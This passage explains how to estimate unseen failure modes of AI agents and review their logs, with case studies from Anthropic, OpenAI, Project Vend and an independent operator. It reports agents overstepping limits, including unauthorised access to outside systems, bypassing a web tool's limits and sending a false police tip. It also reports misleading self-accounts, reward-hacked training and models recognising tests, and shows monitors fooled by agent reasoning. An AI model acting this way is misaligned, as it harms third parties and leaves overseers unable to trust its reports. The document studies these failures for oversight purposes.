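Li and colleagues tested this on 4,961 sessions in which people used coding agents on real projects. A language model had described the failures, and software had grouped the descriptions into 538 modes. When the team drew sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to certify that the chance of a new mode in the next session was below 10%. That chance was only about 15% at the start, when every failure was new, so 10% is a modest target. The sessions contained about 740 failures, so most of the 538 modes had occurred only once. The shop might need fewer runs, because its failures repeat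 more often.

### How many modes are missing

The number of unseen failure modes is harder to estimate than the chance of encountering one. A hundred modes that each occur once in a million runs would add 100 to the total but hardly change which failures the shop sees next week.

The ecological statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate that uses the modes seen once and the modes seen twice. Suppose that all the rare modes are equally common, and that the shop should expect λ cases of each in its 400 runs. Then there should be λ times as many modes seen once as never seen, and λ/2 times as many seen twice as seen once. The shop has seen four modes once and one mode, duplicate payment, twice. So λ/2 is 1/4, λ is 1/2, and the number never seen is 4 divided by 1/2, or eight. With *f*₁ for the modes seen once and *f*₂ for those seen twice, the estimate of the total is

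10 + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 10 + 16/2 = 18.

There is also a bias-corrected version:

10 + *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)) = 10 + 12/4 = 13.

The two estimates differ so much because only one failure mode occurred exactly twice. The first formula divides by the number of such modes, so it gives a very high total when that number happens to be low and no answer when it is zero. The correction adds one to the number, which makes the estimate vary less. Both estimates are still sensitive to single cases. If reviewers had missed one of the three false confirmations, two modes would have occurred twice, and the estimates would be 14 and 12.

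Both versions also depend on the unseen modes being about as common as those seen once. Otherwise, as Böhme explains, Chao's estimate is a lower bound. Nobody can calculate from 400 runs whether the agent also has 50 modes that each occur once in a million runs. The shop can conclude that it is probably missing at least a few modes, but it shouldn't report 13 or 18 as the total.

The choice makes little difference to the forecast for the next few months. A formula that Böhme describes predicts about three new modes in the next 60 failures if eight are missing, and about two if three are missing. An older formula by Good and Toulmin also gives two. Ecologists advise against forecasting further ahead than the length of the original sample. The Good–Toulmin formula can become unstable beyond that point, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes, and it predicts minus 4.2 million new modes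 for the shop's next 120 failures.

### Modes that reviewers overlooked

The estimates so far assume that the reviewers found every mode in the logs. To check this, the shop can borrow another method from ecology, capture–recapture. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked.

In the shop's version, two reviewers read the 60 logs separately. One found nine modes and the other found eight, with seven on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found seven of the first reviewer's nine, or 78%. If she also found 78% of all the modes in the logs, the total is 9 × 8 / 7, or about 10.3. Together they found ten, so they probably missed few.

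The estimate of 10.3 assumes that the reviewers miss things independently. If both begin with the customer's complaint, they will tend to overlook the same silent failures, and the true number will be higher. The method also counts only modes present in those 60 logs, while Chao's 18 includes modes that haven't occurred yet, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

The calculation also works for individual failures. If two reviewers read the same sample of the 340 unmarked runs, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of the share of failures each one notices. The shop needs that share for the last column of the table above.

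### Where the assumptions fail

Most of these formulas assume that runs are independent draws from a fixed mix of tasks and that the agent stays the same, but a refund desk rarely meets these conditions.

**The mix of tasks shifts.** Suppose the agent mishandles one gift return in 50, and gift returns make up 2% of refunds in summer. That is one failure in 2,500 runs, and a 400-run summer trial has about a 15% chance of showing it. In January, gift returns rise to 30% of refunds, so the failure occurs about once in 167 runs. The same caveat applies to the RAND figures. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list exchange about the RAND report, Thomas (2016) pointed out that the mileages support a comparison with human drivers only if the cars meet the same range of conditions with the same frequency.

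If the size of a shift is known, Li and colleagues can correct for it by giving more weight to the types of session that will be more common in use. When they drew short sessions twice as often as long ones and corrected for it, testing took only 100 to 200 more sessions. But the shop would have to know January's mix of sessions in advance, and weighting can't help if the trial included no gift returns.

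If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions after run 250, only the last 150 of its 400 runs test the version it will keep using. If none of those 150 runs includes a payment to the wrong customer, the upper limit on the rate of that failure is 2% instead of 0.75%. A small change may leave most of the agent's behaviour as it was, but the shop would need to justify counting the earlier runs.

A forecast can be too low when the process changes along the way. The fuzzer in Böhme's tests adapts its inputs to what it has already found. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, it had run 70.5% of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

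**Failures cluster.** If both of the shop's duplicate payments happened during the same outage of the payment tool, they are closer to one event than two. Counting them as one leaves five modes seen once and none seen twice. Chao's estimate then rises from 18 to 20, based on the variant of the formula for when no mode occurs exactly twice. Clustering also affects the rule of three. If problems usually affect ten runs in a row, 400 runs offer about as many chances to see one as 40 independent runs.

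The estimates also depend on how reviewers define the categories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that if near-identical items stay in separate categories, more of them appear to occur only once, and the Good–Turing estimate is too high. At a refund desk, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and group different failures together. If the reviewers put the four failures that each occurred once under "other", no mode has occurred exactly once, and the estimated chance that the next failure is new falls from 7% to zero, even though the agent hasn't changed.

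### Rare and severe failures

Even if all the assumptions held, waiting would not reveal the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million runs has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Whether that matters depends on the damage it does, which none of these formulas take into account. If the agent overpays by €40 in 5.5% of runs, the shop loses an average of €2.20 per refund. A data leak that costs €2 million and happens once in 100,000 refunds costs an average of €20 per refund, yet 400 runs have only a 0.4% chance of including one. Li and colleagues point out that this limits any method based on sampling, because if the possible harm has no upper bound, a failure too rare to detect can still account for most of the expected cost.

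One alternative is to forecast rare failures from how close the system comes to them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour, such as help with making a dangerous chemical. The probability is tiny for most queries but larger for a few, and the largest probability found grows predictably with the number of queries. By extending that trend, the researchers could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. For the shop, that would mean using 400 runs to forecast the risks in up to 400,000.

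Another approach is to search for the behaviour deliberately, for example by training the model on responses that show it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests whether such methods find examples that the unaltered model would plausibly produce, since a forced failure may look different from a natural one. To get enough natural examples for comparison, the team drew 50 million responses from a small model for each of 20 prompts, a billion in all. They then labelled the responses for seven behaviours that software can easily recognise, such as swearing or switching into Chinese. Misconduct by an agent over a dozen steps would take far more computation to sample and would be harder to label.

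Deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model before release, adds runs without exposing customers, but the rule of three still applies to those runs. Forecasting and deliberate search can avoid this limit only for behaviour somebody has already thought to look for. To guard against a severe failure nobody has imagined, the shop has to rely on limiting what the agent can do, for example by capping payments or blocking access to other customers' records.

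## Reviewing logs by machine, and what large searches missed

A failure that happens once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs to show up, and somebody has to read the logs to find it. If a refund log takes five minutes to read, the shop's 10,000 refunds a year would take about 830 hours, nearly half of one employee's working year. AI companies have far more to read. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 logs. At half an hour per log, the faster end of what Deshpande and colleagues report for their annotators, one person working full time would need about 40 years.

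Organisations therefore leave most of the first reading to language models, and the review usually has three stages. First, a model reads each log and writes a short note on every step that looks wrong, with a quotation so that someone can check it. Then the same model or another program groups the notes that seem to describe the same problem. Finally, people read the groups and some of the logs behind them, and decide which groups are real failure modes.

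Reviewers can easily skimp on the last step. A model that groups notes by their wording would probably put the duplicate payments with the overpayments, and a reviewer who reads only the group's name won't notice.

Searching for rare failures also produces many false alarms. Suppose the agent sends order details to the wrong customer in one run out of 1,000, and a model reviewing the logs flags 90% of these runs but also 2% of the others. In 10,000 runs it will flag nine of the ten leaks and about 200 harmless runs, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. A reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is a real leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with the tasks on which the company trains its models. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags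 as false positives, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Automating grounded theory

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, a program that carries out the whole procedure of grounded theory with language models. One model reads each log in chunks, keeping a memo of what came before. For each incident, it records a label of two to five words, the steps involved and a short quotation. A second model sorts the labels from a batch of logs into categories and defines them. A third compares these categories with the running list and adds, merges, splits or flags each one. The rounds end when two in a row each add fewer categories than a set threshold. A last model then writes an overall account of how the agents behave. Each category is linked to the logs behind it, so a person can check it.

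AutoTraceGT merges a new category into an existing one whenever the two are compatible. This keeps the list short, but it also makes the number of new categories level off sooner, and a rare failure mode can be merged into a common one. Reaching the stopping point is therefore weak evidence that the list is complete. Lu and colleagues note that their stopping rule is not identical to saturation as sociologists understand it.

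The team ran the program on more than 7,500 logs in six collections and reports that it found 73 to 91% of the failure modes that people had listed. The team made this comparison only for the three collections in which experts had already analysed about 500 logs each. The logs in the other three, which cover customer service, web browsing and bug fixing, record only whether the run succeeded.

| | Household tasks (simulated) | Research questions | Online shopping |
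|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in the experts' list | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Categories in AutoTraceGT's list | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Experts' categories that AutoTraceGT recovered | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| AutoTraceGT's categories with a match in the experts' list | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Runs in which AutoTraceGT's list covers the expert's explanation | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

The last row is probably the most useful for an organisation with failures to fix. On research questions, AutoTraceGT recovered almost three-quarters of the experts' categories but covered their explanations in only 58% of runs, so some of the categories it missed were probably common. The percentages are also less precise than their decimals imply. Nine of ten categories would be 90%, not 90.9%, so the percentages can't have come from simply counting the categories listed.

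Experts wrote the original lists, but GPT-5 judged whether they matched the categories produced by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same family. The two models may interpret a vague category in the same generous way. However, Lu and colleagues found that different models produced similar lists from the same logs, which makes it less likely that one model simply invented the categories. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out blind spots that all current models share.

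Some of the categories without a match look like failures the experts missed. On research questions, agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out. On household tasks, they sometimes produced no valid action when the task required one, which the experts' list did not separate from attempting an invalid or impossible action. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which ran agents in 347 automatically generated environments, found a similar failure in different tasks, when an agent that had to make a particular tool call kept planning it until the run ended. But 40% of the categories for household tasks had no match, and some of these may be restatements or noise. Lu and colleagues advise treating all the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

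A recovery rate also depends on how finely each side divides its failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which describes another program for building such lists from logs, argues that there is no hidden true list to recover. *ProbeAgent*, for example, turned 1,244 failures into 536 descriptions and sorted 107 groups of them under "instruction violation" alone. Someone with a single category for disobeyed instructions could count that category as recovered after seeing any one of those groups. So the 75% measures agreement with one team's way of dividing failures, and doesn't show that only 25% of all failure modes remain unknown.

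Lu and colleagues also tested whether their categories help predict from the first part of a log whether a run will fail. For comparison, they had a model write a list of categories from a few example logs, using an ordinary prompt. AutoTraceGT's list gave better predictions on bug fixing with all four models they tried, but the simpler list did better with all four on customer service, the collection closest to a refund desk. The shop could reasonably start with the ordinary prompt and use the time saved to check the results.

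### Questions about the whole collection

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) describes a program from Scale, a company that sells data and software for AI. The program starts with a question, such as why refunds for partial returns go wrong, and breaks it into hypotheses. It then tests each hypothesis on the whole collection of logs and reports its findings with supporting evidence. It uses the whole collection because each log covers only one run, and patterns show up only across many runs.

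Scale gives an example from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. In four of 391 runs, agents found copies of the benchmark online that included the answers, and the outcome check marked all four runs correct. Someone who read only the failed runs would have missed all four, and someone who read 30 of the 391 runs at random would have had about a 27% chance of seeing at least one.

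In another example, a bug caused agents to waste at least 128 turns. They usually recovered on the next turn, so a list of the first error behind each failed run would have left the bug out. The shop might lose turns in a similar way, for example if an order lookup regularly fails on the first attempt.

Scale chose these examples and is adding the program to a product it sells, so the examples show what such a search can find but not how often its findings are right. That rate is also hard to measure, because a claim about a whole collection can be supported by accurate quotations and still exaggerate how common the problem is. A reviewer has to check the count as well as the quotations.

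### Finding the error within a log

Both programs depend on a model's ability to notice errors. Deshpande and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking models to find the errors in the 148 logs that their annotators had labelled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% on a measure that requires both the right type of error and the right location. Models have since become much better at long technical tasks, so the score probably understates what current ones can do.

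The test was also demanding, with more than five errors per log on average. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) set a narrower test. They collected 115 failed runs from structured software workflows, incident management, and open-ended work with files and web pages. People marked the critical failure step in each run, and the team built a program to find that step automatically. Even this test is stricter than necessary for anyone who only wants to know which runs a person should read, because a model can point to the wrong step and still pick out the right run.

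The shop can use its own logs to test the model on that easier task. It gives the model all 400 runs without saying which ones failed, and counts how many of the 60 known failures the model flags. If the model flags 48, it has found 80%. But the known failures are the ones somebody noticed, so the model may do worse on silent failures. People also need to read some of the other runs it flags, because each may be a false alarm or a failure that everyone missed.

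### Anthropic's searches of its evaluation logs

Anthropic began the best-documented large search after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and accessed another company's systems. Anthropic searched logs from evaluations, which test what a model can do, rather than logs from ordinary supervised work. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. The failures are therefore poor evidence of what an agent would do at a refund desk, but the search shows what can go wrong when a company looks through old logs.

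Anthropic started its review on 23 July with the 141,006 runs in which it thought its model Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, a configuration error had left a supposedly sealed security exercise connected to the internet, and the model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest incident dated from April. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

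*Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that until then Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of logs afterwards. The company doesn't give the sample's size. A random 10% sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and the reviewing model would still have had to recognise it.

In August, while assembling logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that the July search had missed. These logs also came from runs with internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many logs and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

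It then widened the search to about 481 million logs, including many evaluations outside cybersecurity, training runs, and the logs of agents that work for other agents. A first stage scanned the logs for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or worse severity.

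Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but a weak one because there were only four. A search that catches half of such cases would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes further, less serious cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-reading tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Its September statement covered only incidents as severe as the first four, so these cases don't contradict it.

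Press reports allow an estimate of the delay in one of these cases. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, on 18 July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, which was about ten weeks after the tip. Anthropic did not contact the police until the week of its October post, nearly 12 weeks after the tip.

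The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. An organization that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have found either case by searching later.

### What the first filter leaves out

The July search missed the fourth incident because the logs that contained it never reached the reviewing stage, so a better reviewer at that stage would not have helped. The later search was much larger, but it also had a first filter, which excluded about 472 million logs. The search was not designed to find harmful actions that left no signs of internet access, such as a model deleting files inside its own test environment.

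A list of categories can also filter out failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from its author's program for labelling experimental runs. The program's first list left out failure modes that dominated the project's logs, although published lists already covered related ones.

At the refund desk, reviewing only the runs that led to a complaint or a payment above €50 would catch many overpayments. It would probably miss the run in which the agent sent one customer's order details to another, unless the recipient complained.

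The shop can check a filter by reading a random sample of the runs it rejects. If 300 rejected runs contain no failure, and the reviewers would have noticed one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for the failure rate among all rejected runs. That is reassuring about common failures but means little for rare ones, because 1% of 472 million logs would be 4.7 million. In the July search, six of 141,006 runs belonged to an incident, or one in 23,501. Ruling out a rate that low would take a random sample of about 70,000 runs.

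Adding a second filter that uses a different signal may catch more failures than taking a larger sample. The shop could select runs by payment amount, and separately by whether the agent opened the records of more than one customer. Each filter might then catch failures that the other misses.

### When the agent's reasons mislead the reviewer

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet access, and in their visible reasoning they mostly treated the systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic took that reasoning as evidence of what the models believed. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have based such strong claims solely on the models' own statements.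 It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

Anthropic tested the stated reasons in two ways. For the incident that concerned it most, it showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the original run, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs that a system was real, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

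The second test restarted the run just before a harmful step, with altered evidence about whether the target was real. When the signs that it was real were stronger, the model said it might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. Yet the model went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. If it had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route.

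In another incident, the same kind of test partly supported the model's account. The model had recognised that its target was real but described it as part of the exercise. When given further evidence that the company was real, it acted against the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, so the model's assumption that it had permission seems to have mattered.

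The reruns in these tests covered only a few turns, and models simulated some of the tool results and graded many of the answers. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR with access to its logs and employees. Still, the method is simple enough for a shop to use. If the agent pays €80 on a €40 order and its reasoning mentions two items, the shop can replay the case in a test system with a record that clearly shows one item. If the agent still pays €80, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

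An agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewing model. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the log of the most concerning incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the agent's reasoning was removed, leaving only instructions, tool calls and results. In a different incident, the agent eventually wrote that it was causing real harm, and the monitor flagged nothing once the reasoning containing that statement was removed. The shop can therefore have its model review each log twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and give a person the runs where the two reviews differ.

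## Reports from agents put to work under supervision

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old evaluation logs. A supervised period should catch failures sooner. Three published cases describe in detail both the agent's work and the changes that resulted. They concern a long-running model inside OpenAI, a small shop in Anthropic's office, and an assistant system run by an independent researcher.

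### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI allowed limited use of it inside the company. OpenAI monitored this use but doesn't say how many people or programs were involved in the monitoring. The records included the model's actions, comments to users and visible reasoning, and were complete enough for OpenAI to reconstruct some of the situations later.

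The monitoring showed that the model sometimes exceeded its permitted limits to finish a task, which OpenAI's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached a limit, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, which short test runs could hardly have shown.

Many safety controls check one action at a time, and OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The shop's refund desk has the same weakness, because three €30 refunds on a €40 order would each pass a €50 cap.

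OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause the run until the user reviews it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

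The replay is encouraging, but it may overstate how much better the new safeguards are. If OpenAI mostly chose cases that the old safeguards had missed, almost any replacement would have caught more of them. Suppose the shop has a check that catches a random half of all overpayments, and it replays 20 that got through. A different check that also catches a random half would catch about ten of those 20, so it would look much better than the old check, which caught none of them. To compare the two fairly, the shop would have to run both on the same new cases. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replay, partly because of chance and partly because the rebuilt situations were imperfect.

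OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It did not say how many runs there were before or after the pause, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate or even set an upper limit on it with the rule of three.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company ran with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack.

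Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent knowing. The customers were Anthropic employees. Almost everyone who dealt with the agent could therefore notice and report its mistakes. The written record included Slack messages, the agent's notes and the shop's finances.

The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes below cost and for a time told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave discounts to many people who pressed for them. An employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes. It was offering them again within days, so a reviewer who stopped reading at the announcement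 would have wrongly marked the problem as solved.

On 31 March 2025, the agent described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. After a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to look for another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the fictional home of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do this, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with them that never took place, at which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

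Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or why it ended. The set-up had misled the agent in some ways, for example by telling it that it was sending emails when its messages went through Slack, but nobody has shown that this caused the episode. The invented meeting is the most useful detail for anyone reviewing logs, because the agent's notes contained a tidy but false explanation that could only be found false by checking other records. A reviewer should treat an agent's notes as part of its behaviour and check them against tool calls and what people remember.

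Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a later phase with newer Claude models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for goods itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Its instructions also required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its quotes became higher and slower but more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

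Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, so customers still got money back in ways not counted as discounts. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite the manager.

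Some failures in this phase were new. The two agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for a large quantity of onions for delivery months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. Someone at a bank or a law firm might have listed unlawful contracts as a risk beforehand, but few people would list them for a shop run from an office fridge.

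It's hard to say which change helped most. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective, which is plausible because they dealt directly with careless quotes. But the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and Anthropic says there was no clear boundary between the phases. The customers' behavior changed too, because employees grew tired of pressing the agent for deals. No shop ran with the new model and the old procedures, so there is no comparison that could separate these effects.

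A test with new customers suggests that the employees' fatigue mattered. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let the agent run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. In Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, nearly 70 journalists talked the older version into giving away almost everything, including a PlayStation 5, and left it more than $1,000 in debt. The newer version, with its manager, resisted for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board documents, and both agents accepted that everything should be free.

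Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that the agent had lost track of its goals as the record of conversations reached the limit of what it could process at once. An Anthropic manager told Stern that everything that broke was something to fix. The newsroom was a harsher test than most shops would face, but it shows how much the results of a supervised period depend on the users. For example, a company that tries out a refund agent on its own employees may never find out how the agent handles a forged receipt.

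Results since then have been mixed. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says he doesn't think people could run the vending machine much better than the agent does now. In a trial with about 25 journalists at Fortune, a later agent rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made.

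A bigger job also brought new kinds of failure. Andon Labs gave another agent, Luna, a shop to run in San Francisco with two human employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders said they were monitoring every interaction and analysing the logs. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. This failure would not have shown up with the vending machine, which had no staff.

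### Eight weeks of silent failures

The people around Claudius could see that something was wrong when it promised to turn up in a blazer. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures that gave no such sign. They occurred in a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs that collect material, write digests and send messages. The assistant was supervised by Wu, who read the output as its user, and by software that ran 4,286 tests and 827 further checks.

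Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each, every automated indicator looked healthy for a time while the system was failing or had already failed. A post-mortem of each incident traced the chain of causes from the first event to what the user saw, and distinguished the trigger, the design flaw that spread the problem, and whatever hid it.

| Class of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
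|---|---|---|
| The environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 | A safeguard relies on a command that the production computer doesn't have |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looks for a file in three wrong places and runs unfiltered for five days |
| An error disappears or loses its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reaches the owner as "Bad Gateway" |
| A model turns corrupted input into a fluent report | 4 | Error messages become an analysis of an industry crisis |
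| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is blind | 8 | A finished job never runs because nobody put it on the schedule |

Fluent but false reports are a class of failure that older software doesn't have. In one incident, a nightly job was looking for themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character caused a request to the model to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error message where the findings belonged. A later model, instructed to find connections in this material, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to Wu as a routine digest. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had no such crisis. Sending the log messages to a separate channel was enough to stop this sequence of errors.

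In another incident, the system saved an automated alert in the same history as an ordinary chat. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In a third incident, a weekly review job recorded success even when its call to the model had failed, and a simple fallback program put leftover headings in place of the model's output. The result looked plausible enough that the failure went unnoticed for weeks.

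In each of the shop's three false confirmations, the conversation with the customer reads like a success. Better wording makes this failure harder to spot, so to find others the shop would have to compare each confirmation with what the payment tool returned.

A person discovered about 70% of the silent failures by noticing something odd in the output, such as a digest that seemed shallow or never arrived. The tests caught almost none, which is expected, since a problem that a test caught would not have become a silent incident. Wu warns that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Still, Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the system's output without writing any code. A model that reviews the previous day's output has also found real problems, but it had faults of its own and once reported that a complete text was cut off.

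The failures went unreported for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system denied access. It also denied access to the tools Wu was using to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the records listed as normal. A log entry should therefore show whether a tool found nothing or was unable to look.

Wu later found that the automated checks would have fully caught none of the first 15 incidents and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of that type of problem. With the new checks Wu then added, the system would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. This is less impressive than it looks because Wu wrote the new checks with these incidents in mind, but it does show that they mostly do what they were written to do.

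A check may run without testing anything. Sixty-seven of Wu's checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu discovered this only after breaking a rule to see whether an alarm would go off. The shop can do the same in a test system by planting an €80 refund on a €40 order to see whether it gets caught.

Supervisors also have to act on what they notice. OpenAI staff saw unwanted agent activity weeks before the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face and did not stop the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shop can reduce this risk by deciding before the first run which signs require stopping the agent and giving whoever is on duty the authority to stop it.

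### Whether fixing incidents treats only symptoms

In all three cases, people found a failure and then changed something to prevent it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in July 2026 that this can leave the underlying problem in place. He credits OpenAI with pausing its long-running model and publishing a candid report. But he thinks the model put finishing its task above following its instructions, and he doubts that it did so mainly because it forgot them. A better monitor catches more of the model's unwanted actions but doesn't make the model less inclined to attempt them. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely attempted such actions, but the replay showed only how much the safeguards caught.

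If a monitor stops a fixed share of forbidden actions, more of them get through as agents do more work. Suppose an agent attempts 100 forbidden actions a month and the monitor stops 95% of them, so five get through. If the agent does ten times as much work and attempts forbidden actions at the same rate, 50 get through. A more capable agent may also be better at avoiding the monitor.

OpenAI reported in July that improving its models on tests derived from incidents had made them behave more safely in actual use, but it published no figures until September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model is given a very hard task and could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, attempted this in 56% of tests run without its usual safeguards. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. These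 figures count attempts, which is what Mowshowitz had asked for.

A broader measure improved less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. But a drop to zero on the test built from a known incident and a drop by half on the broader one would be expected if developers fix familiar failures more thoroughly than the tendency behind them.

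Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, as saying that the results look like "whack-a-mole". It also reports that Astra often recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, therefore considered low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests to be weak evidence either way. When the UK's AI Security Institute simulated conditions like those behind the summer's incidents, Astra went beyond its permitted scope, so the zero in OpenAI's test evidently doesn't carry over to every similar situation.

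OpenAI looked for deeper causes, and Axios reports that the company's investigation found cases in which training had rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended methods. OpenAI lists more careful and consistent grading during training among the changes that went into Astra. That change goes further than responding to one incident, although the published results can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

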